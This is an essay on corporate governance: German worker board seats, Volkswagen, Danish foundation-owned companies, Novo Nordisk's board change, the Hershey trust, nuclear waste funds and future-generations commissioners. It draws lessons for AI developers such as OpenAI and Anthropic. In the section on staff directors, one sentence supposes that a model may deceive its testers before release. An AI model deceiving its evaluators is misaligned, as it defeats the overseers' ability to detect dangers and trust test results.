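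The studies also aren't equally good at finding causes. Whether a company was founded just before or just after a surprise deadline is almost a matter of luck, but companies that need many people to produce their sales are more likely to pass 2,000 employees and get equal representation. They would look overstaffed in this comparison even if the workers' members had no influence. Gorton and Schmid adjusted carefully for size, using stock market value, sales or the number of employees, and the discount remained. But a company with 5,000 employees can differ from one with 1,500 in ways that no adjustment for size removes.

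Part of the discount might not be a loss. If a company is worth €150 million on the stock market and €100 million in its accounts, the ratio of the two is 1.5. If the board members elected by its workers persuade it to add €25 million of machines that are worth exactly what they cost, the ratio falls to 1.4, although nobody is poorer. But this could explain only a small part of a 31% gap.

*Corporate Governance and Employee Power in the Boardroom* (Balsmeier, Bermig and colleagues, 2011) found that among the largest listed German companies, market value first rose with workers' power on the board and then fell. This pattern is plausible and offers one way to reconcile the results, but it comes from comparing companies that also differ in other ways. Giving workers some seats probably costs shareholders little, though equal representation may well lower the value of their shares.

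We can infer little from either result about harm to outsiders, because a company can pay well, invest heavily and please its shareholders while polluting the air.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's workers have more power than the general law gives them. The 1976 law leaves in force part of a special Volkswagen law from 1960, which requires the approval of two thirds of the supervisory board to build or move a factory, so the workers' ten members can block any such plan. The state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, owns about a fifth of the voting shares and has two of the shareholders' ten seats. Its politicians also want jobs in the state, so on many questions the workers can hope for twelve votes out of twenty.

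In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The fraud had gone on for years, and German courts later convicted several former managers and engineers. Nobody has shown that the supervisory board members elected by workers knew about it.

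They had certainly been using their influence. In April 2015 the chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to push out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The workers' leaders and Lower Saxony's premier backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned instead. Berthold Huber, a former head of IG Metall, became acting chair and was still in that role when the scandal broke. In 2004, as a workers' representative at Siemens, he had told a newspaper that codetermination was about securing a company's future through investment and innovation, in contrast to shareholders' short-term interests.

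Volkswagen's worker-elected directors didn't hear about the emissions cheating in time, if they heard at all, although Boeing's experience gives some reason to hope that such directors would hear about problems that managers hide. The people who knew were mainly specialists in engine development, while the workers' leaders on the board came mostly from the works council and the union. Even an engineer who knew a board member had a reason to stay quiet, because meeting the American limits honestly would have made the cars more expensive or less pleasant to drive, and lower sales would have threatened colleagues' jobs.

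It would be unfair to blame codetermination for Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The shareholders' representatives also missed it, and regulators missed it for years. Mitsubishi Motors, a Japanese company without German-style workers' seats, admitted in 2016 that it had manipulated fuel economy tests. The Volkswagen case is better evidence that workers with a strong position on the board won't necessarily protect people outside the company. Neither the city dwellers who breathed the fumes nor the buyers whose cars lost value had a seat on the board.

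More than half of Volkswagen's employees work outside Germany, but only those in Germany elect the workers' members of the supervisory board. The European Union's highest court accepted this rule in 2017, in a case about the travel company TUI. If the board has to choose between a factory in Lower Saxony and one in Spain, the Spanish workers depend on the goodwill of people whose own jobs are at stake. Even unselfish German members could favour the German factory, because they hear every day from colleagues who might lose their jobs and hardly ever from the workers in Spain who might get them.

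Managers can also buy the cooperation of workers' representatives. In the 1990s and early 2000s Klaus Volkert, who led Volkswagen's works council and sat on the supervisory board, received nearly €2 million in secret bonuses. A court convicted the personnel chief, Peter Hartz, in 2007 and Volkert in 2008. The one-third participation law forbids companies to favour or disadvantage workers' board members. The ban on disadvantaging them gets more attention, but a chief executive who wants a board that raises few objections may find favours more useful than threats.

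### Staff directors at an AI developer

In one respect, the case for a staff seat is stronger at an AI developer than at a car maker, because the staff learn of dangers earlier. A researcher may see a model deceive its testers months before the model has any users, and long before a regulator could notice. But Volkswagen's engineers also knew early, and a staff director would help only if people in the right teams knew her and trusted her with bad news.

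The German rule for senior staff suggests a way to elect a director who understands safety and security. Safety and security researchers are a minority at any AI developer, so product and sales teams could easily outvote them in an ordinary election. The researchers could instead nominate two candidates, and the whole staff could choose between them. The winner would have the technical knowledge, and enough support elsewhere in the company that managers couldn't dismiss her as speaking for only one department.

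A director elected by workers would also need protection at work. It would be easy to copy German law's ban on penalising her and its high bar for removing her. But these rules would protect only the director, and three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 have written that their former colleagues are afraid to raise concerns. If employees are afraid to talk to her, she will be no better informed than an outsider, so the ban on retaliation should also cover the people who bring her information.

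Employee stock ownership is a bigger obstacle. Employees of AI developers often hold a large part of their wealth in company stock, while a German car worker depends mainly on wages and a secure job and may own no shares in the company. If a staff director owns $5 million of stock and a three-month delay lowers the price by 4%, voting for the delay costs her $200,000. Her friends at work, who vote for her, lose money too. Jäger and colleagues' reassuring findings may not apply to AI developers, because they come from companies where the directors elected by workers had little reason to care about the share price.

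The company could require a director elected by workers to sell her shares before taking the seat, and pay her in cash while she holds it. This would remove her own conflict of interest but not that of the employees who elected her. At Anthropic, where employees already have their own class of shares, a board seat would not change what they stand to gain from a launch.

Some of these difficulties would matter less if a neutral member had the deciding vote. The coal and steel rule requires such a member, who must have no significant financial interest and whom both sides normally have to accept. This person could decide between a founder's directors and the staff's, or between a founder's and a trust's. The rule also has a procedure for deadlock, which Anthropic seems to need, since an empty seat on its board could favour the founders. A deadline, a list of three names and a court to review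 refusals would make it harder to benefit from delay. But both sides choose a neutral member they can accept, so someone who alarmed both founders and staff would never get the seat, even if the public wanted her there.

Headcount is also a poor guide to how much representation an AI developer needs. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, when its products already had users all over the world. Under the German thresholds, workers would elect a third of the supervisory board at a company of that size and half at a supermarket chain with 2,500 employees. Tying seats to headcount makes sense if the purpose is to protect workers from their employer, but much less sense if it is to protect everyone else, because the number of people an AI model affects has almost nothing to do with how many people built it.

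The staff of these companies are also unlike most of the people they affect. They are mostly well paid and highly educated, live in a few expensive cities, and chose to build this technology. A staff director could tell the board that a model had behaved strangely in testing, which no outsider would know. But she would have no special knowledge of what happens to a translator who loses clients to AI, or to a pensioner who gets a scam call in an AI imitation of his grandson's voice.

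## Danish foundations that own companies

At many large Danish companies, most of the shareholders' votes belong to a foundation, which has no owners of its own to please. Such foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. They have chosen their companies' directors for generations. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust began to play roughly the same role a few years ago.

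### How an enterprise foundation works

An enterprise foundation is a nonprofit organisation without owners that controls a business. An entrepreneur usually sets one up towards the end of his career by giving it most of the votes in his company, and under Danish law he can't take the gift back. He writes the foundation's charter and picks its first board. The board then normally chooses its own new members. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, report that these foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies.

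Foundation charters typically put the company first. The Hempel Foundation, for example, must first secure the continuation and development of the Hempel companies, and only then supports cultural, scientific and other good causes. A foundation can control a company without owning most of its capital. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's share capital but 77% of the votes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025).

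The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. The academy's members elect their own successors, so a self-selecting group still chooses the board, but its members are scientists who have not made their careers in brewing.

The company that the foundation owns has an ordinary board. The foundation uses its votes at the shareholders' meeting to elect most of the directors, employees elect the others, and the board appoints the chief executive. Employees may also elect a third of the foundation's own board, but they did so at only 21% of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied.

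Foundation directors have little to gain personally from the company's success. Those in the study earned a little over $13,000 a year on average, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and they had no stock options. Their average age was 64, so few were hoping to impress a future employer. Nobody outside the board could remove them for poor results.

### A supervisor with narrow powers

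The Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) supervises the foundations. It checks that they obey the law and their charters but can't intervene in business decisions. It can replace a foundation's directors only for gross violations, which don't include running the company badly. Private citizens generally can't sue over mismanagement either.

One concern of the Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) is money that leaves a foundation improperly. In a 2017 decision, it examined a foundation's grants, loans and fees, and its dealings with its founder, over about two years (Erhvervsstyrelsen, 2017). A foundation can also ask the authority for permission in advance. In June 2024, the Danish government wanted the Novo Nordisk Foundation to join a project to protect nature and biodiversity. The Foundation's lawyers asked the authority to confirm that joining was allowed or to consent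 to it as an extraordinary step (Plesner, *Anmodning om Erhvervsstyrelsens bekræftelse eller samtykke til ekstraordinær disposition*, 2024).

Governments, like investors, can try to use a rich foundation for their own projects, so it helps to have a supervisor check each project against the charter. In this case, though, the supervisor was part of the same government that had made the request.

Foundations also have official recommendations on how to govern themselves. *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse* (Komitéen for god Fondsledelse, 2025) explains that these are voluntary, but that the law requires each board to report on every one. Journalists and researchers can check these reports, even where the authority has no power to act.

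### Debt, managers and survival

Standard economic theory predicts that companies will do badly under directors who earn little, own no shares and can't lose their jobs. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others, and also with family companies, defined as those in which a family held at least 5%. The estimates below adjust for size, industry and profitability.

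| Measure | Compared with all other companies | Compared with family companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of assets financed by equity instead of debt | 11 percentage points higher | 6 percentage points higher |
| Top managers leaving each year, per 100 companies | 7 fewer | 3 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Odds of closing or disappearing into another company | About a third lower | No clear difference |
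| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

Foundation-owned companies clearly borrow less, which makes it easier to survive a bad year. The difference on the index is tiny and comes mostly from how they finance themselves. Among larger companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower than others on the investment part of the index, so a foundation's patience seems to lead more to a strong balance sheet than to ambitious investment.

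These owners are also less tolerant of failure than their reputation suggests. After a year of losses, managers left foundation-owned companies about as often as they left other companies, and more often than they left family companies. A likely reason is that a foundation can dismiss a manager more easily than a family can dismiss a relative.

Thomsen and colleagues also estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond the age of 40, compared with 10% of other companies. This comparison overstates the foundations' advantage. If an entrepreneur starts a brewery in 1950 and gives it to a foundation in 1980, its first thirty years count as survival under foundation ownership, although the foundation didn't exist yet. A rival brewery that failed in 1965 counts against the other group, because it closed before its founder could set up a foundation.

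The researchers acknowledge this problem and also look at companies that had already reached the age of 30. About 70% of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, compared with 20% of the others. This comparison excludes companies that closed early, but it doesn't account for founders choosing which companies to put into foundations. A founder who wants his company to last for ever probably has one that can pay for its own growth, and is unlikely to set up a foundation for a failing business. The researchers accept that long-term thinking may be partly a cause of foundation ownership rather than a result of it.

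Family companies are probably the fairest comparison, because they also tend to have patient owners. Compared with them, foundation-owned companies no longer have a statistically significant lower risk of disappearing. So Steen Thomsen's claim in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that industrial foundations "live five times longer" than other types of company seems too strong. In a 2019 correction to the study, Thomsen and colleagues added that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the research. This is a reason to prefer the more cautious figures, although it doesn't make the others wrong.

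The evidence on profits is mixed. Hansmann and Thomsen report that from 1982 to 2008 foundation-owned companies earned about the same return on equity as other Danish companies, with smaller swings from year to year. But foreign buyers often took over the most profitable of the other companies, which removed them from the comparison. In Germany, foundation-owned companies did somewhat worse financially than similar family companies, according to *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany*. Still, though few economists would have guessed it, directors whom nobody can remove seem to manage about as well as those whom shareholders can dismiss.

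### The same people on two boards

Some foundations and their companies are only legally separate. At 39% of the 110 companies in Hansmann and Thomsen's study, the foundation's board was made up entirely of company directors. Other foundations and companies had separate boards and offices.

Companies with at most two directors on the foundation's board earned 6.4% a year on their assets, while those with three or more earned 3.8%. The best results came where company directors filled some of the foundation's seats but no more than a quarter. Companies with no shared directors at all did worse than average, perhaps because those foundations knew too little about the business. (Only 7% of the companies were in this position, so this part of the result rests on very few cases.)

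Profits may have shaped the boards, since a profitable company can more easily afford outside directors and a separate office for its foundation. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen combined board separation with five other features, such as outside shareholders and separate offices, into an index. A company's score in 1998 predicted its profits in 2003–2008, but its 1998 profits did not predict a higher score later. This makes it more likely that governance affected profits. But with so few companies, they couldn't isolate the effect of overlapping boards, and they don't claim that a company could nearly double its returns by moving one director.

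Danish savings banks are a more worrying example. A 1988 law let them become ordinary companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Of 17 banks that converted, six survived to 2009. Several failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics blamed the failures partly on poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. Parliament abolished the requirement for overlapping boards in 2011.

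Besides overlap, the banks' foundations may have had another weakness, which is that they came from an act of parliament and had no famous founder. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors of the older foundations work hard because they see themselves as heirs to such a founder. If a board chooses its own members and nobody can remove them, much depends on whether its members still feel bound by the original purpose, and that feeling can fade without anyone breaking a rule.

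### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Novo Nordisk became Europe's most valuable company because of Wegovy, then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. Hipwell and Parker (2025) report in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* that Lars Rebien Sørensen joined the board as an observer when the company replaced its chief executive in 2025. Sørensen had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and chaired the Foundation since 2018. He pushed the board to name a new chief executive faster and criticised it for reacting too slowly to the company's decline in the United States.

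By October the directors were offering to bring in a few board members with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation wanted a much bigger change (Novo Nordisk, 2025). It also didn't want to wait for the annual meeting in March, because the company's markets were changing so fast (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). It proposed Sørensen as chair for two to three years, to support the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, and to find a long-term chair.

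Chair Helge Lund, his deputy and five other independent directors decided not to stand again. Lund told shareholders that the directors and the Foundation could not agree on "governance principles" or on the future board. The seven directors could have stood anyway, but the Foundation, with 77% of the votes, would have voted them out.

Shareholders met 24 days after the announcement, on November 14. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason (The Financial Express, *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote*, 2025). Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice-chair, and Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels as members. Mikael Dolsten, another of the Foundation's candidates, had withdrawn before the vote.

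Only five of the twelve previous directors stayed. One was Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, the company through which the Foundation holds its shares. Employees had elected the other four. These four could argue their case on the board, but they could not stop the Foundation from electing whomever it liked, and the company's announcements don't record what they thought of the change. Because the Foundation couldn't vote them out, they provided most of the board's continuity, which has some value at a company whose medicines take many years to develop.

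The change also gave the employees' representatives four of nine seats instead of four of twelve, and Novo Nordisk (2025) lists at least one of them on every committee. If the board decides by simple majority, they needed one other director to win a vote instead of three. The Foundation planned to add three directors in March 2026, which would reduce the employees' share to a third again.

Shareholders renewed the board's mandate at that meeting, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026), an automated digest. Later in 2026 the company raised its forecast for the year because sales of its diabetes and weight-loss drugs were growing. It's too early to credit the new directors with this, since Doustdar had announced his plans before they arrived. The old board also had a respectable record, because sales had risen by 129% since 2020.

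Whether or not the Foundation was right about the business, it overruled a board of experienced professionals in less than a month. It was still a patient owner with no intention of selling, but it had lost patience with the directors. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* reports that Sørensen told investors the Foundation doesn't want to be this involved permanently.

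In the meantime, Sørensen chairs both the company and the Foundation that is supposed to oversee it. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, but his successor there, Lars Green, also sits on the Foundation's board. If the recovery disappoints, the people who can replace Sørensen will be colleagues on a board he leads. The Business Authority can't step in, because a poor choice of chair isn't illegal.

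### An attorney general and a chocolate company

American tax law has discouraged foundations from controlling companies since 1969. The trust that Milton Hershey created for a school for poor children is an exception and still controls his chocolate company. The trust's directors choose their own successors, as in most Danish foundations, but Pennsylvania's attorney general can take them to court to protect the charity.

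In 2002 the trust began looking for a buyer for the company, because more than half its money was in that one investment. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Mike Fisher, the attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block any sale temporarily. The directors then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

It's doubtful that this helped the school. In a 2008 study, Sitkoff and Klick found that, after adjusting for the wider market, Hershey's shares rose by about 25% on news of a possible sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trust dropped the plan. They concluded that the intervention cost the charity hundreds of millions of dollars. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the company did much better than its industry and the stock market over the four years around the episode. But a company can do well and still be worth more to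 a buyer, and the school would have been safer with its money spread across many investments. Fisher also answered to voters, who included the company's workers but not the school's pupils.

The attorney general's office used its power more conventionally in 2016. After investigating the trust's spending and possible conflicts of interest, it negotiated an agreement that required long-serving directors to leave and limited others to ten years. The Danish authority would have struggled to get such an agreement from directors who had obeyed the law. In Pennsylvania, the possibility of a lawsuit let the office bring new people onto a board that chose its own members.

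### What carries over to AI developers

The Danish foundations' main strength is that they have no owners who want their money back, and a board that chooses its successors carefully can stick to a purpose for longer than any one director serves. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust could share this strength. Danish experience also suggests that this kind of control needn't ruin a company commercially, which should reassure investors.

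The OpenAI Foundation could replace OpenAI's directors much as Novo Nordisk's foundation did at its company. But if Anthropic's trust acted without anyone else's consent, it would fall one vote short of the majority it would need to do what Sørensen did.

The figures on overlapping boards raise doubts about OpenAI's arrangement, in which nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Denmark once required a smaller overlap at its savings banks, then dropped the requirement. Anthropic's trust shares no members with the company's board, so it depends heavily on its rights to information. One or two shared directors might be a sensible compromise for both, but the Danish study measured profits, and nobody knows whether the same arrangement is best for safety.

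Drift in oversight is a greater danger at an AI developer than at a brewery. Falling profits will eventually reveal that a Danish foundation has neglected its company, but if a trust's members stop paying attention to catastrophic risk, there may be no visible sign until a catastrophe happens. An outside enforcer is therefore more important for an AI developer. OpenAI has two, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but Anthropic's trust has no public equivalent.

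The Hershey case shows that an enforcer can also stray from a trust's purpose. An attorney general who depends on local voters may hesitate to support a pause that would eliminate thousands of well-paid jobs in the state. Carlsberg's arrangement avoids elections by having a scientific academy make the appointments, and an AI developer's trust could let a similar body fill some of its seats. The academy would have no power over its appointees during their terms, but it could decline to reappoint those who had lost interest in the purpose.

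The biggest difference between Danish foundations and AI developers is their purpose. Danish foundations exist to keep a company going, and studies of them count survival as success, whereas an AI developer's mission may require it to abandon a model, stop training for a year or even close. Directors who saw themselves as heirs to a great founder seem to have served Danish companies well, but the same loyalty could make it very hard for directors to shut down what the founder built. Grants add to the pressure to keep going, because a foundation that funds medical research from its company's profits would lose that income if the company stopped. An AI developer's charter could state that preserving the company is not part of the mission, and the foundation could keep enough money outside the company to honour its grants during a long pause.

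## Nuclear waste funds and offices for future generations

Nuclear waste bodies have to plan for a time none of their directors will see. Clearing Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, will take until about 2125 and cost £136 billion at 2023–24 prices, according to the National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024). Most people who will live near such sites then haven't been born, so they can't elect a director as German workers do. Britain and Canada have tried to protect them by making the nuclear industry set money aside, and Canada has also asked communities for their consent. Hungary and Wales appointed officials to speak for future people.

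### Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund

Britain created the Nuclear Liabilities Fund in 1996, when it privatised British Energy, the company that then owned eight nuclear power stations. The Fund pays to remove the fuel, take down the buildings and restore the sites, and covers some of the cost of managing spent fuel. The Fund's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025) projects spending in every decade until 2121.

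The Fund has five trustees, who are also the directors of its operating company. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Governance and stakeholders* explains that the energy secretary appoints three of them and the other two come from EDF, the French company that bought the stations in 2009. People who live near the stations don't appoint any. It makes sense for the state to have the majority, because it has promised to pay if the Fund runs out. EDF's trustees know the stations well, but EDF also sends the Fund its bills, so a separate team of officials checks the bills.

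Even five seats can be hard to fill. Until August 2024, a senior government official sat on the board temporarily because it had too few members. A fund that lasts 125 years will need many trustees, and at times it will probably have to appoint whoever is available.

The Fund started with £223 million. This money and British Energy's own payments were meant to cover all the costs, but in 2002 British Energy ran into financial trouble and needed emergency government loans. Under a rescue completed in 2005, the government agreed to cover any shortfall in the Fund. In return for taking on more of the costs, the Fund received rights to British Energy shares, and it sold the shares in 2007 and 2009 for a total of £6.7 billion (the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *History*).

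The estimated cost doubled in real terms between 2004–05 and 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022) reports that in 2021 EDF expected the work to cost £23.5 billion and the Fund had £14.8 billion. The government put in £5.1 billion in 2020, mainly because removing the fuel would cost more than expected. It added £5.6 billion in 2022, mainly because it had decided to raise corporation tax, which the Fund pays.

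By March 2025 the Fund had £20.7 billion for work expected to cost £27.2 billion, and investment growth should cover the difference. The two recent government payments equal about half of what the Fund now holds. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the 2009 sale to EDF had left taxpayers with a disproportionate share of the risk (World Nuclear News' *UK parliament committee reviews AGR decommissioning funding*).

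It's also debatable how much of this money Britain has saved. About 80% of the Fund is in an account at the Treasury, so the government has in effect borrowed the money, and taxpayers in the 2030s and 2040s will have to repay it. This is still better than an unwritten promise, because the government owes a definite sum to a separate body that can use it for only one purpose. But the headline figure overstates how much of the burden the Fund takes off later taxpayers.

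Having the money doesn't guarantee permission to spend it either. Once EDF has removed the fuel, stations pass to a state body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. The Fund still pays, but the spending counts towards the budget limit of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to its *Main Estimate 2026-27*. The Treasury has agreed in principle to allow for this spending, initially about £115 million. A future Treasury that wanted to hold down spending could presumably allow less, even with billions in the Fund.

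In July 2026 the Public Accounts Committee wrote to the Treasury and the energy department about "the decision to no longer pre-fund decommissioning" (*Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury*, 2026). If the government stops saving in advance, taxpayers will have to pay for any further increase in costs when the bills arrive, which is what the Fund was meant to prevent. The state appoints most of the trustees and guarantees the Fund, but it also decides whether to keep paying into it.

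### A bill that arrives in a hundred years

Trustees work out how much to save today for a distant cost by dividing the future bill by what one pound will have grown to by then. At an annual return of *r*, one pound becomes (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰ pounds after a century.

The Nuclear Liabilities Fund's target is to earn 4.8% a year over its whole life. At that rate £1 grows to about £109 in a hundred years, so the trustees would need to set aside £9.2 million today to meet a bill then of £1 billion, in the money of the time. If the money earns 3.8% instead, £1 grows to only £42 and they would need £24 million, 2.6 times as much.

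Nobody knows what investments will earn over the next century, so a board under pressure will be tempted to assume a slightly higher return. That can turn a shortfall into a surplus without adding any money, and the directors will have died long before anyone can prove them wrong. Britain's public accounts show how much these assumptions matter. The energy department says that changes to discount rates caused large swings in the value of its nuclear liabilities in 2023–24 and 2024–25, although the waste itself had hardly changed.

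The Fund's trustees calculate that the part of the Fund invested for growth needs to earn 6.6% a year, but they aim for 7.3% in case the work costs more than expected. Over the ten years to March 2025, a short period for a plan that runs until 2121, it earned 6.9%, and over the last three years only 4.3%.

Discounting future money makes sense because money can earn a return in the meantime, but that doesn't mean an injury in 2125 matters less than the same injury today. A board that discounted deaths at the same 4.8% a year as money would treat 109 deaths a century from now as equal to one death today, which very few people would openly defend.

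### Canada's waste organisation and its willing hosts

Canada's Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002 made the companies that produce nuclear waste responsible for managing it. Ontario Power Generation, Hydro-Québec and New Brunswick Power had to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), and they choose its board. They also had to start paying into trust funds immediately. Ontario Power Generation first paid C$500 million, then had to pay at least C$100 million a year until the government approved a plan.

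The act also required the NWMO to have an advisory council. The NWMO's board appoints the council's members and must try to include people with expertise in science, public affairs and traditional Indigenous knowledge. Once a region is chosen for the waste, local governments and Indigenous organisations there can also nominate members. The council comments in writing on the NWMO's main reports to the government. This lets affected parties give their views publicly, but the waste producers run the organisation.

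The NWMO gave local people much more power than this when it chose a site. It plans to bury the used fuel deep in rock, at a cost of about C$26 billion. It promised to build only where it had a willing host, though the law didn't require this promise. In 2010 it invited communities to come forward, and 22 did. After years of geological and social studies, two areas in Ontario remained.

One of the two candidate areas was near the small town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, in north-western Ontario. Ignace's council agreed in July 2024, after a poll in which 77% of those who took part were in favour. Wabigoon Lake's members voted in November to go on to the next stage. The other area was South Bruce, farming country near Lake Huron, where 51% voted yes in a referendum but the Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not yet decided. On November 28, 2024, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization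 (NWMO) chose the site near Ignace.

This was a considerable achievement compared with how countries used to pick nuclear sites, but the outcome depended in large part on which communities counted as hosts, and several groups had reasons to feel left out. Ignace is about 40 kilometres from the site. The Eagle Lake First Nation, which also regards the land as part of its territory, went to court over the decision. Lorries or trains will carry most of the waste more than a thousand kilometres from southern Ontario, and towns along the way didn't get a vote.

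Money also complicates consent, because a town richer than Ignace could have refused more easily. Ignace stands to receive about C$170 million over several decades, a lot for a town of about 1,200 people that has lost much of its industry. Still, it seems fair to pay people for accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else, and the NWMO also paid for communities to get advice from independent experts.

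### An advisory seat, a board seat and a veto

Suppose the NWMO's engineers propose a waste container that would save C$500 million. The advisory council could publish a report explaining why it thinks the container would corrode too soon. The board might change its mind to avoid embarrassment, or it might proceed with the container anyway.

A director nominated by the host community would probably hear about the container earlier. She could ask to see the engineers' calculations and try to persuade the other directors in private, but they could outvote her. She would also owe a duty to the whole organisation, which has good reasons to save C$500 million.

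Sizewell C, Britain's newest nuclear project, shows the risk of relying on board seats to protect the public interest. The public is providing most of the money for the power station, which is under construction in Suffolk, but the government has given up majority control and will depend heavily on its influence on the company's boards. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) finds it "simply not credible" that public and private interests will always align. Directors for the public can dispute how extra costs are shared, but investors have already agreed the terms. If construction costs reach the top of the expected range, consumers could pay an extra £9.8 billion during construction and £12 billion afterwards, while private investors would add only £30 million.

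With a veto, the host community could refuse the cheaper container whatever the directors thought. The NWMO would have to produce better evidence, pay for the original design or look for another site. But a community could also veto a good plan, and if every community used its veto, the waste would stay in its current storage, near much larger populations.

A veto also loses its force over time. Wabigoon Lake agreed only to further study and plans its own approval process before construction, so it can still refuse. Once thousands of containers are underground, refusing will have very little effect. The people who voted in 2024 were also deciding for people who will live there in 2300, who can't vote and won't receive the C$170 million. Hungary and Wales tried to address this by appointing someone to speak for future generations.

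### Hungary's commissioner

In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. He needed the votes of two thirds of its members. He had a six-year term and a staff of about 35.

Fülöp dealt mainly with the environment. He could investigate complaints, comment on bills, demand documents and take part in court cases. He could also call on anyone damaging the environment to stop, and go to court if they didn't. For example, he objected to a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site. Nobody built the station, but local winemakers had also fought it and may deserve more of the credit.

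The office lasted less than four years in its original form. In 2010 the Fidesz party won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution alone. In January 2012 the party merged three of Hungary's four parliamentary commissioners into one office. The advocate for future generations became a deputy with a smaller staff, who had to ask the head of the office to open an investigation or bring a case to the Constitutional Court. The demotion seemed inconsistent with the new constitution, which requires everyone to preserve natural resources for future generations.

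The deputy has been of some use. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit. The deputy had criticised the law, but the president of Hungary took it to the court, and a future president might not share the deputy's concerns.

The same reform ended the data protection commissioner's term early and gave his work to a separate new authority. European Union law requires data protection authorities to be independent, and in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken that law. The ruling didn't give the commissioner his job back. Still, a court outside Hungary could enforce the independence of his office, and nobody could do the same for Fülöp's.

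Israel's experience was similar. Its parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and never replaced him after his term ended in 2006. Governments find these offices easy to drop because the future generations they represent can't object.

### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

Wales created its commissioner through the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. Sophie Howe served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker followed her. The Welsh government also funds the office, which has had a budget of around £1.5 million a year, and could cut that funding.

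The commissioner's powers are weaker than Fülöp's were. The act requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner advises them and can review how they make decisions and recommend changes. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or has found another way to achieve the same thing. It must also publish its response. The commissioner can't stop a project or fine anyone.

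Her best-known intervention concerned a new motorway around Newport, which would have cost well over £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands. Howe argued that the plan didn't fit the act. In 2019 Mark Drakeford, the first minister, rejected it even though the inspector who led the public inquiry had recommended building it. Drakeford cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it's hard to say how much Howe influenced him, but she at least gave a politician who already had doubts defensible reasons to reject the road.

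In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use the act to challenge a school closure, because its duties were too general to give anyone the right to do so. The act works mostly through advice, publicity and reports by the Auditor General for Wales, who must examine how each public body follows it.

The Welsh office may have lasted longer than Hungary's because it has its own act, whose duties would still bind public bodies if the commissioner resigned. It also costs little, and it can embarrass ministers but can't take a project away from them. The simplest explanation, though, may be political luck. Labour, which passed the act, led every Welsh government in the commissioner's first ten years. Fülöp's office faced a hostile two-thirds majority after two years, and the Welsh office might not have survived that either.

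A deeper objection to both offices is that nobody knows what future people want. Howe called for trials of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. People born in 2080 may think that was wise or absurd. They can't tell their representative what they want or replace her if she gets it wrong, as living constituents can, so she has to guess and will probably assume they agree with her.

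### Applying this to AI developers

An AI developer could easily copy the practice of saving early by paying part of its revenue each year to separate trustees, who would compensate people its models harm and keep monitoring old models if the company failed. British Energy needed emergency loans only six years after privatisation, so the trustees should collect the money while business is good.

The trustees should also own as little of the developer's stock as possible. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund profited from its British Energy shares, but an AI developer's shares would probably collapse after a serious accident, just when the trustees had to pay. The OpenAI Foundation has this problem because most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

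Consent is useful when a risk is tied to a place. A town can refuse a data centre, and a hospital can refuse to try a new medical model on its patients. Developers could follow the NWMO in paying for independent advice and asking for consent again at each stage. But a model released worldwide has no host community. If Ignace had refused the waste, it would have gone elsewhere or stayed in storage, whereas people in a town that refuses an AI model can still get phone calls from fraudsters who use it.

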